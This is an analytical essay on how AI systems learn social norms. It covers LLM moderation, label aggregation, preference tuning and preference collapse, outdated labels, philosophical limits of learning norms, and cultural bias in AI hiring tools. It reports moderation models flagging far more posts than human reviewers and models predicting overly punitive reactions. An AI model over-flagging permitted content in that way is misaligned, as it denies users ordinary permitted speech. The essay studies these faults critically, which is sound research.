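An employer or a website can give an LLM a written rule and ask for a verdict without collecting any labels, so it is unclear whether the 2023 result applies to such a system. In a related test, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared models' moderation of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky with the research team's own decisions. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the team judged 27 unsafe. Models that received only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more. Adding detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and brought the models' decisions closer to the team's.

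Even with the complete policy, the models remained somewhat stricter than the team. Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts and was right in 55% of its flags, which implies about 33 flagged posts. GPT-5.6 flagged about 50, nearly twice as many as the team, yet missed 42% of the unsafe ones. The experiment does not isolate the effect that Balagopalan and colleagues found, because nobody asked the models the factual and normative questions separately. The remedy also looks different, since telling models about the exceptions closed much of their gap, while telling human annotators about the setting did not close theirs.

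In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people and six models how observers would respond to 450 everyday norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for another person's work. People expected observers to do nothing 22% of the time for family and close friends, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, although the commercial ones also expected more inaction from strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people continued to prefer restraint.

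The models' harshness in that study was mostly about punishment. The commercial models other than Claude rated the wrongness of the acts much as people did. A model can evidently recognise a violation and still misjudge how much it matters. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* reports that models used as judges can likewise identify the same moral considerations as people but give them the wrong weight, whereas human annotators who are good at identifying considerations also tend to be good at weighing them.

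The same model also gives different answers to the descriptive and normative versions of a question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared the two versions in 697 paired scenarios, recording whether each answer treated the groups equally. In hiring, GPT-5.5 treated the groups equally in all 150 scenarios when the question was descriptive, but distinguished between them in 66 when it was normative. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, switched between equal and unequal treatment in 36% of all scenarios. A switch is not necessarily a mistake, since someone may believe that two groups are equally able and still think that an employer should do more for one of them. But an auditor who asked GPT-5.5 only the descriptive hiring questions would have missed that it sometimes distinguished between groups.

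Small changes in wording or order can also affect a model's judgements. According to *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), models interpret everyday sentences containing words such as "should" as stronger obligations than people do. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that moving the exceptions within a policy, without changing its meaning, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

People who judge whether someone has broken a rule consider its purpose as well as its text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgements also followed both, even after changes to the instructions and the rating scale, though the models leaned towards the text in one set of cases. On the whole, current models seem to understand rules fairly well, but they are too strict in how readily they flag a case and in what they expect to happen to the offender.

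### How a vote removes a minority

A developer who has asked the right question still has to turn many judgements into one label, usually by taking the most common judgement. Suppose that 70% of the annotators in a pool consider an interview answer full of "we" evasive, and the other 30% consider it courteous. If one annotator labels each answer, 30% of the labels will be "courteous". If three annotators vote, the label is "courteous" only when at least two of them come from the minority, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. With 21 annotators, it is 2.6%. A developer who pays for more annotators per answer to improve the labels therefore removes the minority's norm more thoroughly.

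Averaging keeps more information than a majority vote, since a score of 0.7 shows that people disagreed. But it does not show whether everyone was unsure or two communities were certain of opposite things. Applying a cut-off turns the average back into a majority verdict, as it did for the modest applicant in the invented hiring system.

Using one annotator per item doesn't protect minority views either. Social Chemistry 101, a widely used dataset released by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues in 2020, contains about 292,000 "rules of thumb" about everyday conduct. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of these rules were labelled by a single person. Minority views remain in such a dataset, but they are scattered across items and look the same as careless labels. A model that learns to give the most likely label will treat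 them as errors.

To examine the disagreement that single labels hide, Galarnyk and colleagues used the 400 rules that 50 annotators had each labelled. The annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing from five bands that ran from under 1% to over 90%. Their answers matched no more often than expected by chance, scoring −0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Any single "correct" answer for these rules therefore depends heavily on the method used to choose it.

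### Whose answers reach the file

Annotators' backgrounds influence which label is chosen. The Swiss and Canadian recruiters gave the same self-promoter very different scores, and in the Belgian study the penalty for a minority style of answering depended on the raters' attitudes and experience. Galarnyk and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results for other subjective labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. They add that knowing annotators' backgrounds can help predict where the annotators will disagree.

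The study also compared the answers of 11 language models with the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but the other three to people earning under $30,000. Every model was closest to people who had never married and had no children. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 100 annotators, all living in the United States, and on models from 2024 or earlier. The ranking also doesn't show how much closer the models were to one group than to the rest. Still, a 60-year-old parent might reasonably want to know about these results before relying on a model's advice about family life.

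Annotators usually have to choose one label even if they think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable, so the format of the question can hide that they would have accepted the other. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 40 accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 20 accept both. If those 20 all choose "not toxic", the comment gets 40% of the votes for "toxic" and falls below a 50% threshold, even though 60% of the annotators would have accepted that label.

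This affects how developers choose a model to act as a judge, because they usually pick the one that most often agrees with the merged human label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that this method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. Existing datasets record only forced choices, so the calculation depends on assumptions about how people choose when two answers seem acceptable. A later section compares possible corrections, including methods that keep the disagreement in the data.

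### From 70% to nearly everyone

In preference tuning, the developer uses raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and rearranging the formula gives its size: r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose a user asks for help describing a successful project at a job interview. If 70% of raters prefer an assertive draft and 30% prefer a modest one, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

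A reward gap of 0.85 in favor of the assertive draft could describe two very different groups of raters. Every rater might be torn and choose the assertive draft seven times in ten. Or 70% of raters might always prefer assertiveness, while the other 30% come from communities where such an answer would be embarrassing. The Bradley–Terry model gives each draft a single reward for all raters, so it treats the second case as if it were the first.

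So far the 30% have affected the size of the gap, but they lose most of that influence when the developer next trains the language model to earn high rewards. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. In the standard version of this training, the best policy multiplies the original odds of an assertive answer by e^(0.85/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

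| Penalty strength β | Assertive answers if the model starts at 50% | Assertive answers if the model starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Of the cases in the table, only the one that starts at 50% with β at 1 reproduces the raters' 70/30 split. The last column shows a model that already favours assertive answers because of its training text. Even with β at 1, it ends up giving assertive answers 90% of the time, although only 70% of raters preferred them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that this kind of distortion can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The paper calls the extreme case, in which the minority's preference disappears, "preference collapse".

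Always following the majority is defensible for a single anonymous request, but it fails the same people every time. If the developer knows nothing about a user, an assertive draft has a 70% chance of satisfying that user. A model that randomly gave assertive drafts to 70% of users and modest drafts to 30% would satisfy only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Over repeated requests, however, a user who prefers modest drafts keeps getting assertive ones, and she may not realise that the model could have written anything else.

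The calculation assumes two possible answers and perfect training. Real models also respond to the rest of the conversation, so a user who asks for modesty will usually get it. Still, there are signs that answers narrow in practice. Besides the loss of spread that Ziaei measured after instruction training, Rai and colleagues found that all six of their models gave less varied answers than people did. Neither study separates the effect of preference tuning from other possible causes.

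Raters' preferences may also be the wrong thing to collect. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that preference tuning fits a model to individuals, or to a combination of individuals, and so leaves out the norms a group enforces. A rater may enjoy reading a boastful answer but know that her colleagues would disapprove of it. In Bicchieri's terms, the rater's comparison of answers records what she likes but not what she believes others expect.

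### Labels grow old

Labels also reflect the norms of the time when they were collected. Annotators worked on Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020, and by the end of that period people around the world were rethinking handshakes and visits to elderly relatives. The labels stay the same when norms change. The developer's test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so a model that applies the norms of 2020 will keep passing its tests even after those norms have changed.

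Over longer periods, labels will tend to become too strict, because everyday norms have on average become more permissive since the early 2000s in the societies where comparable surveys exist. Language models also learn from text more recent than the labels, but they were poor at estimating how norms had changed over those two decades. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's decisions rest on "a warped mirror of past language", and that communities therefore need people to interpret how members use words now.

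A new written rule can quickly bring an old model up to date. In the study of safety judges, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the intended direction. But someone has to notice that a norm has changed before they can write the new rule, and communities seldom announce their unwritten norms.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether a model could pick up a current norm by watching, using norms that no training data would contain. They placed a newcomer, a small language model, among other models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The others followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered "No response." without explaining why. They also withheld their reasoning, which left the newcomer less likely to solve the problem.

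An AI newcomer that could consult its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. Adding a component designed to infer the group's norms helped a great deal, though success varied widely with the type of norm. The models also copied irrelevant habits. In one case the real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the model also treated a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. Penalties for unnecessary copying did not fix this. The rules were deliberately silly, and real norms come with more clues, but the results still make it risky to assume that a deployed model will correct its outdated labels simply by interacting with people.

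### Social Chemistry 101 inside a model

Social Chemistry 101 shows how the norms of particular communities can spread through training data. Its situations come from a Reddit forum for confessions, another where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly, the advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of short everyday stories. Annotators in the United States then wrote and labelled rules of behaviour for these situations. People who post family quarrels to a forum for assigning blame are not typical members of any society, and the strangers who reply have no relationship with the family to protect.

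*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun et al., 2026) describes the norms of these Reddit users as often confrontational and concerned with justice. To test what happens when such a dataset becomes training material, the researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on 2,894 records about fairness and cheating, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They trained a second version of each model on inverted rules, which GPT-5 mini had written to contradict the originals, and compared both versions with the untouched model.

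The inverted rules had a large effect on the Llama model. Before fine-tuning, 90% of its answers on a set of 1,819 test items were both correct by the dataset's standards and consistent with the rule it stated. Afterwards, only 19% were, and 63% were wrong but consistent. The model also answered a separate set of dilemmas, such as whether to reveal favouritism in an appointment or stay silent. After fine-tuning, about 85% of these answers relied mainly on self-interest, for example protecting a reputation. A Qwen model changed less and still gave mostly moral reasons.

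These inverted rules belong to no community, and the texts that contained them were also much longer than the originals, so some of the effect may come from GPT-5 mini's style. The original rules provide more direct evidence about Reddit's norms, but that evidence is mixed. Words that were frequent in the training texts also became frequent in the models' answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86. But the norms the Llama model expressed changed fairly little, and its share of correct and consistent answers fell from 90% to 67%. This may be because Llama had already learned from much of the same material, since the dataset had been public for years before the model's release. The experiment shows that fewer than 3,000 examples can replace the norms a model applies, but it is weaker evidence that models adopt Reddit's particular norms.

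Rai and colleagues took their 450 scenarios from the same dataset. No one has tested whether the dataset's origins are linked to the punitive reactions that their models predicted. A model trained on thousands of strangers condemning one another might well predict too much condemnation, but the forums are only a small part of such models' training data.

Whoever deploys a model can also override what it learned from the labels. When Nguyen and colleagues added a standing instruction to value honesty and fairness, every version of the Llama model justified its choices by moral principle, including the one trained on inverted rules. With the opposite instruction, the original model cited self-interest in 85% of its answers.

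## Could more data close the gap?

Many of the errors described so far look like faults in the data. A developer could survey more societies, ask annotators for verdicts as well as facts, and keep minority answers in the dataset. But several philosophers have argued that nobody can settle in advance how a norm applies to every new case. If they are right, some errors might remain no matter how much data a developer collected. Most of these philosophers were writing about people who follow rules, long before language models existed, and not all of their arguments apply to a system that learns from examples.

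### A hat in church and a toy car in the park

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared two ways of teaching a norm. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out which parts of what his father did matter, such as which hand he used or whether he put the hat under the seat. The first boy seems to have nothing left to work out.

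Hart argued that the difference between teaching a standard by rule and teaching it by example is smaller than it looks. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Rules of interpretation cannot remove the doubt, because they contain general words that need interpreting too. Hart called this "open texture." General standards apply clearly to some cases but leave others unsettled, whether people teach them by rule or by example.

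Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought that a rule's language never determines an outcome by itself, even in clear cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample to Hart, in which local people want to set up a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but one has to know what the rule is for before deciding whether it keeps the truck out.

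More careful drafting would not solve the problem because, as Hart argued, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have no settled aim for the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody thought of one. Whoever rules on the toy car can give good reasons, but the ruling is still "in effect a choice".

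A system trained on a million park disputes would have been trained on more odd vehicles than any council had considered, but it could not learn what the council had decided about toy cars if the council had decided nothing. How often a rule leaves such cases undecided depends on the subject. Hart noted that few circumstances change people's view of killing, so a rule with a short list of exceptions works well, whereas the care a person should take varies with almost every situation. Norms about modesty or supervision are more like norms about care.

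### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, particularism, on which sound moral judgement does not depend on principles at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases this view on the claim that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to think it is blue. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

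More data alone cannot close the gap for some decision systems. Suppose that saying "we" improves an interview answer about teamwork by ten points and lowers an answer about the applicant's own duties by ten. If a system adds a fixed number of points for each feature and is trained on both questions equally often, it will learn to give "we" zero points, no matter how many interviews it is trained on. The developer has to let the points for "we" depend on the question, and neural networks can learn such dependencies from examples.

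The difficulty returns if any feature can change the effect of any other. Thirty yes-or-no features form about a billion combinations, far more than a developer can collect. People cannot have met them all either, so any learner must judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. On Dancy's account, people manage this because an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which a feature such as cruelty can matter, much as a speaker knows the uses of "and". The word joins two numbers in "two and two make four", but does something different when a parent finds a child out of bed and begins, "And what do you think you are doing?" Language models handle both uses without a definition, which makes Dancy's account encouraging for machine learning.

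In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy rejected his critics' argument that people can learn moral concepts from instances only if the instances share something that a principle could state. Guarini (2013) reports that Dancy suggested neural networks might show how people learn from instances without such a shared feature.

Guarini tested the idea on a very small scale. The network classified cases in which Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die, for various motives and with various consequences. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. The network grouped similar cases together without information about which were similar, but Guarini concluded that its behaviour fitted a middle position better than Dancy's. Each feature always pushed the verdict in the same direction, though how strongly depended on the rest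 of the case. The training method may have encouraged this, because Guarini gave the network a verdict on each partial description as the case unfolded, which let it learn how each added phrase affected the verdict.

### Knowing what to notice

The answer depends on which similarities a learner picks up. McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that no rulebook can specify them. However subtle the rules, anyone who applied them mechanically would eventually reach an answer that seemed wrong. In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. An unkind person could know all the same facts without seeing the friend's trouble as the one that matters, and no ranking of concerns drawn up beforehand would pick out the right fact every time.

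McDowell supported this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's understanding of the instruction and the pupil's. McDowell argued that a rule in the head is not enough to make people continue in the same way, and that they do so because they share a way of life, including a sense of what resembles what and of what is outrageous or funny. This argument is a more serious challenge to machine learning than Dancy's, because any finite set of training examples also fits many continuations.

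It applies especially to evaluative concepts such as "neglectful", because on McDowell's view their cases share no factual feature that an outsider could pick out. Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) calls such concepts "shapeless". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some societies may even have different concepts of courage. If so, more examples of one society's usage would illustrate the wrong concept for another.

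However, a person can grasp the point of a concept without sharing it. The philosopher Bernard Williams conceded that a sympathetic observer could learn to predict how insiders would use a word without accepting their values. Anthropologists do this, and a model trained on insiders' conversations might too.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, directed similar arguments at computers. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver changes gear at a prescribed speed, while an experienced driver responds to the situation without consulting a rule. If experts have no rules to report, programmers cannot write their skill into software. That was a good objection to the hand-written programs of the time. Dreyfus later argued that neural networks would generalise as people do only if they shared our sense of what is relevant, and that this sense comes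 from having human needs and a human body.

*Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) lists other skills that philosophers have compared to moral perception, including improvising jazz and, as Stuart Hampshire suggested in 1978, translating texts. Language models now translate fluently although nobody wrote the rules for them. A skill that is hard to put into written rules can therefore still be learned from examples.

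### What models have learned without rules

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) describes Delphi, a neural network trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classed helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad, and its developers did not have to specify when helping stops being good. It also did well on situations that were not in its training data. More recent language models estimate American norms more accurately than most Americans do.

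The models' mistakes also suggest that the gap comes from a lack of data. The models do well on American norms but badly on how other societies differ, and they do best on behaviour that people often write about, such as kissing in public. If machines could not learn unwritten norms, they should do badly on American norms too. But these results concern average opinions of short scenarios, which leave out most of what a care worker or an interviewer would notice.

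Graff doubts that a larger training set would be enough, and uses the example of a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, whether the robot should tell the family depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and whether the relatives are overbearing, among many other things. A rule about "appropriately concerned" relatives would still require the robot to recognise appropriate concern, which people show in countless ways. A good carer also responds to tone of voice and years of shared history, which developers can rarely put into a training example. If two patients have identical records but only one has an overbearing family, a system given only the records must treat them alike, no matter how many records of the same kind are added to its training data.

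Graff also objects that nobody could be confident a network had learned the right lesson. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake a panda it had recognised for a gibbon. People correct one another by explaining what was wrong and watching for signs of understanding, but Graff argues that developers can only retrain a network. That argument is now partly out of date, since people can correct language models in ordinary words, as researchers did when they gave content-moderation models a list of exceptions. But models easily produce convincing signs of understanding, so a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it has understood than one from a person, and developers still have to test the model on new cases.

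### When there is no settled answer to learn

In a divided community, some people will disagree with the system's verdict no matter how many residents its developer surveys. If 60% of a town thinks the mother who relied on the aunt next door was neglectful, a single verdict will contradict at least 40% of residents. A larger survey will give a better estimate of the split, and a system that reports the split instead of a verdict can be exactly right, but the agency will still have to decide whether to investigate.

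When norms are changing, adding older judgements can also make an estimate worse. Suppose acceptance of some practice rises steadily from 40% to 60% over ten years, and a developer collects 100 judgements a year. The average of all 1,000 will be about 50%, ten points behind current opinion. Using only the last year's judgements reduces that lag to one point, but the small sample brings a random error of about five points. The typical error is smallest, at about four points, when the developer uses roughly the last two years' judgements. A developer who knew that the trend was steady could extrapolate, but norms sometimes change abruptly, as they did for handshakes in 2020.

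If human judgements vary over time, annotators' answers are also an unstable standard for testing a model, as Kierans and colleagues point out. Decisions can influence the norm itself. In Hart's example, each ruling on a toy car makes the council's aim more definite. Similarly, an agency that follows a prediction of last year's opinion reinforces the old norm, even if its software was meant only to describe what people think.

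### Predicting, judging and having the standing to judge

Much of the dispute about data confuses three things: predicting people's judgments, making a judgment, and having the standing to make it. A pollster may predict that a jury will convict without having a view on the defendant's guilt. A law student who has studied the evidence may reach a well-reasoned verdict, but only the jury's verdict can convict the defendant, and the jurors owe the defendant a fair hearing.

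More data can improve prediction if it is recent, comes from the right population and includes the facts that people respond to. But accurate prediction does not guarantee good judgement. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports critics' objection to Delphi that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view and "is not inherently correct".

Kierans and colleagues argue in an August 2026 position paper that researchers mostly test whether models share people's moral values and neglect whether models can apply moral norms in context. They use "norms" to mean principles from ethical theories, not the social norms of a community. Caring about harm, for example, is a value, but it doesn't settle what to do. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means regardless of the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks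 how a compassionate person would act. To apply a norm in the paper's sense, a model has to identify the relevant features of a case and give a valid argument from a theory's principles to a verdict.

Kierans and colleagues compared nine existing tests. None fully checked whether a model could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, and only three did so in part. One test defined moral reasoning as applying principles, but scored models using a psychological framework that describes what people care about. The researchers' proposed remedies include datasets in which experts show how principles apply, so they regard the gap as partly a shortage of data.

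McDowell's kind person would do poorly on some of the tests that Kierans and colleagues want, because someone can see that a friend needs company without being able to derive this from a theory. A test of social norms would have the same problem, since people follow many norms they can't state. But for both McDowell and Kierans and colleagues, the hardest step is noticing which fact matters, as the kind person does. According to the position paper, nobody has a general computational account of how people do this. Test designers can only check for the features they thought of themselves.

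Whether more data could teach a model to judge well is an open question. Models already consider a rule's purpose as well as its text, which is some evidence that they can learn to do so. A stronger test would use cases where the raters share a known prejudice and the reasons clearly support a different verdict. A system that had only learned to predict those raters would repeat the prejudice.

Unlike skill, standing comes from a person's role and relationship to others. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a defendant facing life in prison, or a patient refused life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for them and takes responsibility for it, even if human experts would agree with everything the AI decided. Susienka also thinks it is not enough for a person to approve the system's output, since supervisors are under pressure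 not to override it.

Part of Susienka's case is weak. Doctors help their patients by using probabilities to choose treatments, which undercuts the complaint that statistical systems judge people by their resemblance to others and the claim that probability tells us nothing about an individual. Nor does a human decision guarantee the attention that Susienka wants, since overworked officials also sign decisions about people they have hardly considered. But an official who signs carelessly has failed in a duty to someone, and it is hard to see how training could give software that duty. Susienka asks for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would let public debate settle which ones.

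### The applicant, the mother and the defendant

The modest applicant's low score is mostly a problem of data and measurement. People who share her manners largely agree about what her "we" means, and the whole interview is recorded. A model that takes account of the interview question can learn when applicants say "we" out of courtesy and when they say it to avoid answering. It needs ratings from people who understand the courtesy and, if possible, a measure of how well such applicants later do the job. Hart's argument applies only to the employer's side. If the firm has never decided how much leadership a "qualified" applicant needs, no survey can reveal the answer.

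More of the philosophical arguments apply to the mother who left her nine-year-old at home while an aunt listened from next door. "Neglectful" is an evaluative word, so ratings from people who understand how her community uses it would help. But the file may not mention the aunt, and collecting other families' files won't add that missing fact. If the neighbours disagree about whether a nine-year-old can be left like this, there is no single verdict to learn. Now suppose the aunt was listening over a phone from across town. Like the toy car, this may be a case nobody has settled, and the agency would have to make a choice. Because the mother could lose her child, she can reasonably demand that a person make that choice and answer for it.

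Standing matters most for a defendant whose sentence depends partly on remorse. If a system could predict perfectly whether people in the defendant's community would call the apology sincere, neither a shortage of data nor McDowell's argument would be a reason to doubt the prediction. A judge would still have to decide how much the community's opinion should affect the sentence, explain the decision to the defendant and defend it on appeal.

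## How do AI hiring tools treat culturally different ways of presenting oneself?

Software may score a modest applicant once or twice before she speaks to a human interviewer. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Some of this software analyzes CVs, some scores recorded interviews and some has applicants play games. All of it relies on assumptions about how a good applicant behaves.

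### From the CV to "culture fit"

The wording of a CV reflects norms about how much credit to claim. One applicant may write that she "led" a product launch, while another who did the same work writes that she "supported" it. Software can pick up such differences without anyone intending it to. Drage and Mackereth (2022) recount in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that in 2018 Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had treated wording in CVs as a proxy for gender and marked women down.

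Interviews reveal much more about an applicant's manners. HireVue transcribes and scores recorded answers, and over 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms in 2023. The company told Axios (*AI can't hear everyone equally*, 2025) that it evaluates candidates only on job-related skills and competencies. That answers a charge of prejudice better than a charge of cultural blindness, because many jobs require communication skills, and what counts as good communication depends on cultural norms.

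Other tools infer personality from video. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting found that changing an applicant's clothes could change the personality reported by one such tool, Retorio. *MIT Technology Review* found that results from another, myInterview, changed with the language of the test. Both tests show that the scores measured something other than a stable trait. Drage and Mackereth argue that tools like these produce the "ideal candidate" they are supposed to identify. They studied the vendors' marketing, not the software, so they could not measure how often the tools go wrong.

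Employers often say they want "culture fit", and software can treat this as similarity to current employees, even if no prompt mentions it. Some interview tools compare an applicant's transcribed words with those of current employees the firm considers successful, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023). The vendor pymetrics similarly used games to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and altruism. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database.

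A model trained this way learns how a firm's employees differ from everyone else, which may have little to do with what makes someone good at the job. Suppose that 80% of the chosen employees play a risk game boldly, compared with 40% of the random profiles. If the two groups count equally, a bold applicant scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 and a cautious one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, only bold applicants pass, even if caution makes no difference to the work. The firm may just have hired bold people in the past. Real models combine many features, and pymetrics also adjusted its models to reduce group differences. But the employer influenced its models mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

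### Indian and British interviews

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models score Indian and UK job interviews. The researchers recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, who recorded answers to five questions for an unspecified job. They transcribed the recordings and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. They told two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as recruiters and not to speculate about the candidate's background. The models scored 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

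Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores than the UK transcripts for hireability, impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. The gap was smaller in a regression controlling for vocabulary, sentence length, reading ease and the use of hedging or assertive words, but UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

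Modesty does not explain these results well. If the models had marked applicants down for downplaying their achievements, the gap in self-promotion would probably be large. It was the smallest of the four, at 0.28 points after adjustment, and Gemini's self-promotion scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither model's ratings of how proudly applicants talked about their experience or education differed significantly either. Hedging words such as "maybe" had no detectable effect on any score.

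The largest gap was in storytelling, which the models scored on whether the applicant "provided a clear and concise story". This criterion reflects an interview convention of describing a situation, then the task, the action taken and the result. Applicants learn the convention from coaching and earlier interviews. Someone who doesn't know it may score badly for giving the same information in another order.

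Rao and colleagues also suggest that the models penalise long sentences, which could disadvantage speakers of formal Indian English. Their regression does not support this, because one of its other variables, reading ease, is itself calculated partly from sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

In the regression, each extra word per sentence lowers hireability by 0.014 points, and each extra point of reading ease lowers it by 0.016. But adding a word to every sentence also lowers reading ease by 1.015 points, which raises hireability by 0.016, so the net effect of sentence length is close to zero (about +0.002). The remaining effect comes from word length, and a transcript with an extra tenth of a syllable per word would score about 0.14 points higher for hireability.

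### Which scores were wrong?

The two groups differed in age and student status as well as country. The Indian participants were all students at the researchers' university, aged 18 to 23. Half the UK participants were 30 or older, and 36 of them were not students. A 20-year-old student has less to say about leadership or past work than a 40-year-old, which would probably lower the storytelling score most, and that score showed the largest gap. The regression did not include age or student status. Comparing the Indian students only with the youngest British students would have been fairer.

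All the UK participants had English as their first language, whereas the Indian participants reported professional fluency, so the data cannot separate the effect of an Indian style of answering from the effect of speaking a second language. Transcription errors may have added to the gap, since the transcription software tends to make more mistakes with non-Western accents. But Rao and colleagues checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors were in names and places, which they had replaced anyway.

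A gap between groups also does not by itself show that the scores are wrong. Rao and colleagues did not have human recruiters rate the transcripts, and nobody was hired, so the scores could not be compared with job performance. Suppose recruiters who knew both countries well would have rated the UK answers 0.3 points higher for hireability because those applicants had more experience. Only about 0.14 of the 0.44-point gap would then be an error. If the recruiters had seen no difference, the whole gap would be an error. The study does not show whether there was an error or how large it was, but it gives good reason to compare such scores with recruiters' ratings before using them across countries.

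In a separate test of names, Rao and colleagues made eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts, using names that signalled a man or a woman, an upper or a lower caste, and northern or southern India. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a slight effect on the scores for hireability and impression, but it disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

This is an encouraging result for caste, though 50 transcripts could miss a small effect. By contrast, the University of Washington (2024) described research in which seven of eight models produced significant amounts of biased text in conversations about race and caste, and the problem was worst for caste. The two findings are compatible because a model may repeat stereotypes when caste is the topic, yet give a long transcript the same score whatever the surname. Names also reflect only a small part of a person's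 culture. Removing them did not close the gap between the Indian and UK transcripts, so anonymising interviews does not remove whatever caused it.

### The same words in another accent

Comparing accents can reveal errors that Rao and colleagues could not find, because two people can say exactly the same thing in different accents. For example, a tool might give one speaker lower scores for both content and delivery, even though both gave the same answer.

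An employer might defend a lower score for delivery, for example if customers would find the speaker hard to follow. But that doesn't justify the lower score for content, because the content was the same. At least one of the content scores must be wrong, whichever country's norms the employer prefers.

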